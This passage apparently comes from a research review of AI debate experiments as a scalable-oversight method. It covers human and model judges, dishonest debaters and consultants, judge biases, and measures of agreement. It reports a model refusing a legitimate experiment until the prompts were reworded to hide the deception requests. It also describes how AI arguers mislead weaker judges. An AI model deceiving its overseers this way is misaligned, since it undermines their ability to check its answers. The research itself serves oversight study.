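
Michael and colleagues point to three differences between their experiment and the earlier ones by Parrish and colleagues. The earlier debates ended after at most one refutation, whereas debaters in the later experiment never knew whether another round was coming. Lying was therefore riskier, because the opponent might get several replies instead of one. Judges in the later experiment could also ask questions. Finally, they saw only what the debaters quoted, while the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the full text.

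Access to the story probably matters most for interpreting the results. A reader who can skim the text has evidence that neither debater selected, and may sensibly give less weight to the arguments of two strangers who are each trying to win. The later judges had only what the debaters told them. Before the debate, 91% of their probabilities were between 45% and 55%, so answering without it would have been little better than guessing. Parrish and colleagues also compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two experts with one, so debate could easily fail the first test and pass the second.

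Pilot sessions provide some separate evidence that judges' questions matter. In these sessions the judge took no part in the debate, which went on until both debaters agreed to stop. Judges were left with basic confusions, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. Much the same failure occurred in the debate about P and BPP. But Michael and colleagues changed the length, the questions and the access to the story together, so their main experiment can't separate the effects.

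### What people do that a classifier can't

Human judges take part in the debate, unlike the digit classifier, which received pixels and produced ten scores. Their participation sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Michael and colleagues print two sessions on the same story, chosen because they are interesting, not because they are typical. The question is why a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

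In the debate, the judge at first put 70% on the wrong answer, complaining that the honest debater hadn't mentioned arms. The debater pointed out that they had. The judge apologised and asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice taken from the Cubans. The judge finished at 99% for the right answer.

In the consultancy, the only expert was defending the wrong answer. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but left out the line, shortly afterwards, in which they claim that a Russian framed them. After eleven speeches, the judge gave up and put 60% on the wrong answer, still suspecting hidden evidence. The digit classifier was also vulnerable to selective evidence, but unlike this judge, it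 had no way to suspect that anything was missing.

Michael and colleagues also sorted the mistaken verdicts by cause, often giving one mistake several causes. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The mistakes in debate had more varied causes:

- In 46%, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
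- In 29%, the liar played to a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could refute anything.
- In 17%, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question.

These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each format, so the exact ranking of the causes is not very reliable. Most of the causes are ordinary lapses. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8% of the mistakes in each format, although student debaters test a judge's resistance to persuasion less than an AI system trained to win would. Some of the lapses look easy to prevent. For example, requiring the judge to wait one more round after changing sides would give the debaters a chance to answer the judge's new reasoning.

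Human judges also learn from their mistakes. The judges found out the right answer after every session, and the whole group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. They advised one another to confront a consultant with a story that supports the opposite answer, and not to trust someone just for being responsive. With GPT-4, they found it useful to ask for a plot summary, because a model assigned the wrong answer might give away the right one. They also usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, though nobody had told them to punish lies heavily. This suggests that practice helps, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure by how much.

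Judges differed widely in ability. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This fits the view that the judge's skill matters. It doesn't test the threshold hypothesis, which predicts that debate will leave some judges worse off than they started, because almost all these judges started near 50–50, with no opinion about the story for a debate to amplify. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied bias directly, with 369 online participants who judged which of two sides was accusing the real culprit, and concludes that cognitive biases do compromise debate. The participants answered questions about bias only after giving their verdict, so that the questions wouldn't prompt them to look for it.

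### Judges who lack the skill

The reading experiments depend on information asymmetry, because a judge who could read the story would need no help. Researchers at New York University later tried to create a capability asymmetry by asking people who had never programmed to judge debates about computer code. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Language models argued for the outputs, and the judges could use a search engine.

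The team ran two pilots with the same design. In each, five judges who had already taken part in debate experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) completed ten debates and ten consultancies between them. In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy programming problems but couldn't lie convincingly about them. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The consultant assigned to defend the answer 1 resorted to metaphor and abstract interpretation, which made the judge suspicious. In another session, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. One judge worked through the function by hand.

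For the second pilot, the team chose much harder problems and switched to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. This model refused to help if its instructions hinted at deception, so the team had to remove every explicit request to mislead the judge. The team gave each debater a step-by-step record of the program running, and altered the liar's copy to fit the wrong answer. The models still made obvious mistakes, now on both sides. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. One judge trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the question was worded. This is a sensible way to catch careless liars, but it works poorly against a liar who is consistent. Judges opened fewer than one web page per session on average.

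The team dropped the project, but its postmortem doesn't treat the outcome as evidence against debate. Judges did so well in consultancy that the experiment couldn't test whether debate would help them. If a dishonest consultant can't fool the judge, a second debater has no mistake to correct. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4's consultancies about the science-fiction stories, where judges caught most of the lies without an opponent's help.

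Models have since become good enough for such an experiment. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. The debates raised non-experts' accuracy from 41.3%, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which still left them wrong more than two times in five.

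## What have experiments with only language-model judges found?

In experiments with only language-model judges, strong models argue, a weaker model picks the winner, and the researchers check its verdicts against an answer key. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind study in which models played every role, used about five million calls to language models. By comparison, Michael and colleagues' study of debates about science-fiction stories had 413 judged sessions.

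### A weaker model in place of a person

The weaker model, which acts as the judge, represents a person supervising an AI system more capable than they are. This assumes that a judge's ability relative to the debaters matters more than whether the judge is a human or a model. If so, a small model judging a large one should behave roughly like a person judging a future AI system, and researchers can use the first case to study the second.

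A model and a person can be weaker than the debaters in different ways. A small model may know more chemistry than most people but lose track of a four-step argument that a person with no chemistry could check reliably. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about simple logic puzzles in which their best judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. A patient person might well have followed the correction.

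Model judges also make errors of their own. In the same study, they often favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second, and did so more in debates than in other formats. The Gemini judges also rated OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lower as a debater than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models prefer text from their own model family. If so, when the judge and debaters come from the same family, as in many experiments, the debaters have an advantage they wouldn't have with a human judge.

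Some researchers doubt that differences between models can represent the gap at all. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which studied debates on subjective questions, lists its model judge as a limitation because such a judge probably doesn't reproduce human judgement where prior beliefs matter. It adds that using a somewhat weaker model as the judge may not be enough of a handicap.

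### Hidden stories at Anthropic

Ansh Radhakrishnan hid information from the judge instead of looking for a large enough gap in ability. His *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates about the same collection of stories that Michael and colleagues used, with two possible answers to each question. As in their study, only the debaters could read the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's.

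All the models started out as versions of Claude 2. Radhakrishnan trained the debaters to win while training the judge to predict the correct answers from their arguments, which made it a task-trained judge. Over the course of training, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which saw the question and answers but no arguments, stayed at about 67% even though it was trained on the same questions.

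The arguments therefore helped, and the judge learned to use them better. But the update reports no consultancy condition, so a single debater might have helped as much as two. More skilled debaters didn't clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan tentatively attributes this to the limits of the models of the time.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether results like these would hold when nothing was hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, all reduced to two answer choices. Three sets came with a text that only the debaters could read. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. The ninth combined questions with images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and the consultant, with three rounds of argument. The judges were Google's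 small Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on both the hidden-text tasks and the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden. The comparison with direct answering was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
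| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When a text was hidden from the judges, every judge did best if the researchers gave it the text. Debate recovered some of the missing information but was a poor substitute for reading. In the last column, Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the middle two judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. One of those two shows a benefit, but it wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

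Consultancy was an easy baseline to beat because half the consultants were assigned wrong answers to defend. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested the strong model arguing for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the text-only questions without hidden text. Judges were much better at noticing its wrong choices in debate than in consultancy, but the opposing debater sometimes talked them out of a correct answer. On the text-only questions without hidden text, the strongest judge was about equally accurate overall with either method, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate. Debate could still be better for training, because a judge that approves a wrong answer during training rewards the mistake.

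Judges did no better with three rounds of debate than with one, or when they saw worked examples first. Asking them to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because they relied on their own poor reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging debates is an unfamiliar task for these models. Developers tune language models mostly on questions that call for an answer, and choose tuning methods by how well the models do on tests in that format, so the models get more practice at answering directly than at judging debates. If they are right, light training might improve the debate results without changing the debaters. Radhakrishnan's experiment supports this, since training on debates raised his judge's accuracy by 4.6 points, while training without them didn't improve the blind judge's accuracy.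 A human judge may also be new to debates, but wouldn't have been trained so heavily on answering questions directly.

### A critic for a proposed answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It treats debate as a way to label rewards. A strong model proposes a solution, and a weaker model labels it correct or incorrect. The label could later serve as the reward in training. Unlike in the usual kind of debate, a second copy of the strong model acts as a critic that can agree or disagree with the proposed solution. The consultancy setup is also different, because the proposer defends its own solution instead of an assigned one. No information is hidden from the judge.

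The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. Judges were scored by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of answers given a label that deserve it with the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that approves everything. Such a judge would be right on 60.8% of the solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378.

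The team's updated post of June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings and includes a condition in which the judge sees the proposed answer with no further argument.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
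| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

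Debate scored higher than consultancy in seven of the eight pairings, but Elasky and colleagues count only five of these as real gains: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen models on code and mathematics, and the gpt-oss models on mathematics. The mathematics results are less impressive when compared with the "answer alone" column. Consultants in mathematics persuaded judges to accept bad answers, which lowered the score debate had to beat. Debate did no better than showing the judge only the answer with the gpt-oss models, and did worse with the smallest judge. The gains on logic and on code with the larger Qwen models are much more solid, at 15 to 19 points over the answer alone.

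Elasky and colleagues found that in the original pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them in every pairing, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and the smaller Qwen critic was better than its judge by less than one point.

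One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without the critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case the program got wrong. With n = 3 and s = 3, no such tree exists, because the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this itself and changed its verdict.

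In another case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks in which it claimed the program had a special rule for n = 0, which it did not, and confidently dismissed the objection. Elasky and colleagues reviewed this judge's correct verdicts and found real checking in 82% of those after consultancy but only 31% of those after debate.

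Even the better judges may have relied on trusting the critic. With the larger Qwen models on code, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but the updated post still concludes that judges were probably, in large part, "rubber stamping" the critic. Deferring to the critic works while the critic is trying to be accurate. A reader objected that a setup where the critic may simply agree is a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the team accepted that it isn't adversarial. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a weak judge would handle a critic trying to mislead it.

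The same reader worried that macro-F1 might overstate debate's advantage because it rewards judges who use both labels about equally often. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller in plain accuracy but still clear, at 10.8 and 10.9 points on logic and 7.6 on code with the larger Qwen models.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depended heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the advantage on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Debate worked as well as before, but the stronger judge needed less help. The wording of the judge's prompt also mattered. The original told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own checks. A simpler prompt made the 35B judge better at consultancy and cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points, but it made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format.

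### Comparing debate with other methods

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the usual measure, the judge's accuracy, doesn't generalise to other oversight methods. Suppose a method lets a strong model pick any answer and requires the judge to believe it. The judge would be very accurate, because current models mostly pick the right answer, but without any oversight taking place. They also think it means little that debate beats consultancy, since this only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

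They propose measuring how much a method rewards an AI system for telling the truth. The researchers run the method once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the system defended. The agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

If the judge gives a truthful system a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A gullible judge might give 0.9 to whatever it hears, and the difference would then be zero despite its confidence. The measure is equivalent to a score for the judge's accuracy in debates where identical debaters speak simultaneously, because both runs produce the same transcript, but not in consultancy.

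Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge, and gave some of the stronger models a calculator. For the reported scores, they replaced the logarithms with a formula equal to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so the maximum is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and a judge that heard no argument scored 1.24. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from consultancy scoring far below that baseline. The judge's questions seem to have lowered consultancy's score, because a single unanswered argument for one side scored 1.23.

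The benchmark makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it still relies on a model judge and on models that lie convincingly when told to. It also reports average results, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the worst cases may matter more for very capable systems.

### When the judge already knows the answer

Language models are trained on a large part of the public internet, often including the material that test questions come from. A judge that can answer a question from its training doesn't need a debate, so an experiment that uses such questions can miss a real benefit of debate.

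Suppose a judge knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. After a debate, it correctly answers a share q of the questions it would otherwise have guessed. Its accuracy rises from k + (1 − k)/2 to k + (1 − k)q, so the gain is (1 − k)(q − ½). If q is 70%, a judge that knows nothing improves by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. A judge that already knows 70% of the answers improves by only 6 points, from 85% to 91%, although the debates are just as informative. If the debater arguing for the wrong answer also talks this second judge out of one in ten of the answers it knew, its accuracy ends at 84%, and debate appears slightly harmful.

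The starting figure of 85% is realistic, since Carro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each about 85% accurate before reading any debate. Researchers can deal with the problem in several ways, but each has a drawback.

Using direct answering as a baseline takes little effort and shows when debate has little room to improve the judge's accuracy, but it doesn't create more room. If Kenton and colleagues are right about tuning, it also compares a task the model has practised, answering questions, with one it hasn't, judging debates. And when a text is hidden from the judge, the judge has less information in the baseline than in the debate, so some improvement is almost guaranteed.

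When the text is hidden, a judge can't already know what a little-read story says unless the story was in its training data. A judge that doesn't know the story may still guess well from the wording of the questions and answers, as the blind judge's 67% suggests. The bigger problem is that the experiment may measure how well debaters find quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' debates about these stories, verified quotations alone helped the judge more than quotations combined with arguments. People supervising advanced AI systems may not have a tool that verifies the evidence.

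A smaller judge model usually knows less, but it is also worse at following arguments. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than when it answered directly, and Qwen3-4B did no better with debate than when it saw only the answer. A useful judge must need help and be able to use it, and the range of models that meet both conditions may be narrow. Choosing a judge because it meets them also makes it harder to claim that the result applies to judges in general.

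**New or harder questions.** Elasky and colleagues collected olympiad problems published in the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have seen. These collections go out of date with each new generation of models. Hard questions also need a reliable answer key. In the team's earlier debates on a popular set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, and 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this result mainly to the answer key. They later found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including tests that no valid program could pass.

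### What model-only results license

Model-only experiments are good for comparing debate rules, because a researcher can hold the judge, questions and proposed answers fixed, change one feature of the debate, and see how hundreds of verdicts change. They are also good for finding causes of failure, such as a judge that repeats an objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this failure on a small sample with known answers before using debate to label rewards, and checking that the critic is better than the judge at classifying that sample. This advice would also make sense for human judges.

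These experiments are not enough to estimate how much debate would help people. Among model judges, the benefit over the answer alone ranges from nothing to almost 19 points, depending on the model and the prompt. The experiments also don't show how well a judge would perform once debaters have trained against it, because all except Radhakrishnan's only prompted the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues all found that further rounds of argument made little or no difference to model judges. Cutting those rounds could save money, but stopping after one round contributed to a quarter of the human judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates. The model results are a good reason to test shorter debates with people, but not to adopt them without that test.

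## Do people and models reach the same verdicts on the same debates?

Researchers can test whether a model judge can stand in for people by giving both the same debates and comparing their verdicts. They can make this comparison in several ways, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three tests of a stand-in

The simplest test is equal accuracy, where the model and the people pick the right answer equally often. A second test is case-by-case agreement, where they pick the same answer in the same debate. Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 two-way debates and each get 80 right. They agree on all 100 debates if they make the same 20 mistakes, but on only 60 if they have no mistakes in common.

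Some agreement is luck. Two judges who each pick the first answer 90% of the time, without reading a word, will agree on about 82% of debates. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If the two judges in the first example each pick the first answer half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 68 debates, which gives a kappa of 0.36. A positive kappa therefore doesn't mean that two judges are misled by the same arguments, since both may be right most of the time. Studying judge hacking requires looking at the mistakes separately.

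The third test is whether the model and the people rank protocols (sets of rules, such as debate and consultancy) in the same order. This test matters most for research, because experimenters mainly use model judges to decide which protocol is worth developing. If a model is ten percentage points less accurate than people under every protocol, its scores still put the protocols in the same order. High case-by-case agreement doesn't guarantee the same ranking. If people are right 80% of the time with debate and 76% with consultancy, a model that agrees with them in 95 cases out of 100 under each protocol could score 75% with debate and 81% with consultancy, which reverses the order.

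### Hidden stories again, with both kinds of judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, collected enough verdicts from people and models to apply the first and third tests. Like Michael and colleagues, they used hidden science-fiction stories and verified quotations. They paired the right answer to each question with the most tempting wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds in both debate and consultancy. Transcripts were limited to 900 words under both protocols, so neither could give the judge more to read.

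The team recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts well. In the main test, they collected 953 human verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Model judges failed the first test because people were more accurate in every condition. They passed the third, at least for these three conditions. Each model judge also did better with debate than with consultancy on a larger set of 400 questions.

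However, debate's lead over consultancy was 22 points with model judges and only 10 with human judges. A researcher who had tested only models would have correctly picked debate but expected more than twice the benefit that people got from it. Most of the discrepancy comes from consultancy, where the models did little better than a judge who believed every consultant. The 60% figure for people without help is less reliable than the others because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

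People were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or questioned the debaters after each round, but model judges were less accurate in debates with questions. In the larger comparison, a model also wrote the questions, so poor questions may explain part of the drop.

Accuracy figures alone can't show how often human and model judges reach the same verdict. If one judge is right in 88% of debates and another in 76%, they could agree on anywhere from 64% to 88% of them. Khan and colleagues' review of the human mistakes gives one reason to expect some overlap with models' mistakes. In 67% of the mistaken verdicts on debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often leaving out a line that would have settled the question. Neither a human nor a model judge can consider a line that neither debater quotes. In 25%, the person had misread the debate or overlooked important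 evidence, and there is less reason to think that a model would err on the same debates.

Later studies don't support a general rule about whether people or models judge better, or about whether rankings carry over from one to the other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that imitated particular kinds of people were more accurate after debate than the people were. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but didn't help most of their model judges as much.

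### Debaters chosen to persuade a model

Khan and colleagues also tested whether arguments selected to persuade a model would mislead people. They used best-of-n, in which the debater wrote up to 16 candidate arguments for each turn and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, scored as most persuasive. This method doesn't need an answer key, so a developer could use it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

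To measure the effect, the team ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system used in chess, where a larger gap means the higher-rated player wins more often. Higher-rated debaters gained more when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models. In consultancy, the judge was less accurate with the more persuasive models, because selection improved dishonest consultants more than honest ones.

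GPT-4-Turbo was both the selector and the main judge, so its improvement might have reflected only its own preferences. But two other model judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, also did better with the stronger debaters. People then judged debates between the most strongly selected GPT-4-Turbo debaters and were right 88% of the time.

That result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that selection helped people. People's accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in the preliminary experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which ranged from no selection to selection combined with revision. The questions and prompts changed between experiments, so a small effect would have been hard to see. People did worse when weaker models debated, but the tournament had already shown that the choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than selection did.

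Khan and colleagues also concluded from results with weaker debaters that people and models differ in what persuades them. Ratings based on model judges' decisions were 141 for GPT-4-Turbo, 79 for Claude 2.1 and −60 for GPT-3.5. The gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 implies that Claude 2.1 should win about 69% of debates between them, yet human judges' results with these two debaters were very similar.

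For the models of late 2023, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were close enough to people's that using them to choose the best of 16 arguments didn't noticeably mislead people in debates. This selection pressure was light, because best-of-16 only picks from arguments the debater would have produced anyway, whereas training can teach a debater new tactics. The debaters had also been through training that encouraged honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, though choosing the wrong answers carefully made this less common.

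### Rating debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models rated 631 opening speeches, a task with no right answer. The speeches came from an earlier IBM project to build a machine that could debate people. Expert debaters gave 152 of them, and automatic systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 language models nearly the same instructions.

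To test case-by-case agreement, researchers took pairs of human raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater in each pair with a model, and recalculated weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. Some models agreed with a human rater about as well as two human raters agreed with each other, and a few did slightly better.

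The strong models nevertheless gave lower scores than people did. Qwen-72B, a large open model, scored the experts' speeches at about 4, as people did. It gave speeches from GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models separate good speeches from bad ones more sharply than people do. The human scores are also averages of 15 people's ratings, which smooths out extremes, whereas each model score is a single rating.

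Because of these differences in scoring, the choice of statistic can change which model looks more human. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B because its scores were distributed more like people's, but the larger model's ranking of the speeches was closer to the ranking by average human score. Consistent harshness lowers a judge's kappa but doesn't affect a rank correlation, which depends only on order. Being equally harsh to both sides wouldn't matter in a debate where the judge simply picks a winner, but it would matter if a training method used the scores as rewards.

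More capable models came closer to people's ranking of the speech sources, but none reproduced it accurately. This comparison is the closest the study comes to the third test, though it ranks sources rather than protocols. The human raters and the models judged single speeches, so the results don't show whether they would weigh a rebuttal the same way.

### When agreement and rankings come apart

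Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that rankings of systems did not stay stable when the judge changed. They used 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with one person's vote for the better answer, and had five models judge the same pairs. Before collecting the main results, they had registered the prediction that rankings would be stable. Researchers have often hoped that a judge who disagrees with people about individual cases will still rank systems as they do, because its mistakes will cancel out.

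| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Rank correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |

Kendall's tau, the rank correlation used here, is the share of chatbot pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.889 means the judge reversed two pairs, and a tau of 0.167 means it reversed 15. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite therefore predicts the ranking well but individual votes poorly, while GPT-6 Luna predicts both poorly. Kappa is lower than it might have been because Han and Kim kept only human votes that picked a winner but allowed the models to declare ties.

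The two larger Claude models matched people's verdicts less well than the smaller one did, so a researcher can't assume that a more capable judge is a more faithful substitute for people. The larger models didn't necessarily judge worse, since people can prefer an inferior answer.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct a judge's bias. On 22 of 23 comparisons with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the human conclusion after 25 verdicts, often fewer than the number of human votes needed. Luna failed to reach it on 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples tested. Similarly, in debate research, collecting more verdicts from a model can give a precise estimate of how a protocol works for that model, but the protocol may still work differently for people.

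A judge can fail the ranking test in a more predictable way, by favouring systems that resemble it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes search experiments in which model judges placed every system built on language models above rankings derived from human relevance judgements. People's judgements gave the opposite order. A debate protocol that produces more polished text might gain a similar advantage with model judges.

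### Order, length and confidence

Some model errors depend on features of a debate unrelated to its content. The order of the answers is the easiest to test, because researchers can swap the answers and ask again. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this with pairs of answers designed to catch out careless judges. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and the more accurate MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%. Current models still have this problem. In Han and Kim's experiment, Opus 5.5 was the most consistent judge but still gave inconsistent verdicts on about one pair in ten.

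In Khan and colleagues' debates, people and GPT-4-Turbo both showed little order bias, while GPT-3.5-Turbo showed much more. When judges saw only the question and the two answers, people had more order bias than GPT-4-Turbo. A plausible explanation is that order influences people mainly when they have no better basis for choosing. Researchers can average out the effect for a model by having it judge every debate twice, once in each order, as Khan and colleagues did. A person would remember the first reading, so experimenters randomise the order across people instead.

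Length is another source of error. When Yang and colleagues added a harmless but empty passage to answers, the rate of bias towards the longer text ranged from about 13% for the MiniMax models to 55% for the smallest Qwen model. GPT-4-Turbo also gave Khan and colleagues' debaters higher ratings when they wrote more, so the team imposed strict word limits. It is less clear whether people share this bias. In a survey of the human judges, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, but that doesn't mean they favoured those arguments.

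Model and human judges differed more clearly in their confidence. When GPT-4-Turbo read the same transcripts as people, it was overconfident, while they were underconfident in debates. It sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap and was still more than 98% sure. People's underconfidence may partly reflect their rating scale, which stopped at 95%. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, found overconfidence among their human judges. Model judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software hadn't verified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

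### Judges who make the same mistakes

Several judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Yang and colleagues measured how correlated a model's errors are by asking it for several verdicts on each case. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of members of a human crowd. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found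 more correlation among the more accurate models, so combining better judges in a panel may help less.

Khan and colleagues' results suggest that people's mistakes in debates are more varied than GPT-4-Turbo's. Pooling up to six human verdicts, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Taking a majority vote of repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised its accuracy by about four percentage points, with no further improvement after three votes. In consultancy, pooling also helped people but made GPT-4-Turbo slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, because some of the gain for people may have come from combining different debates on the same question.

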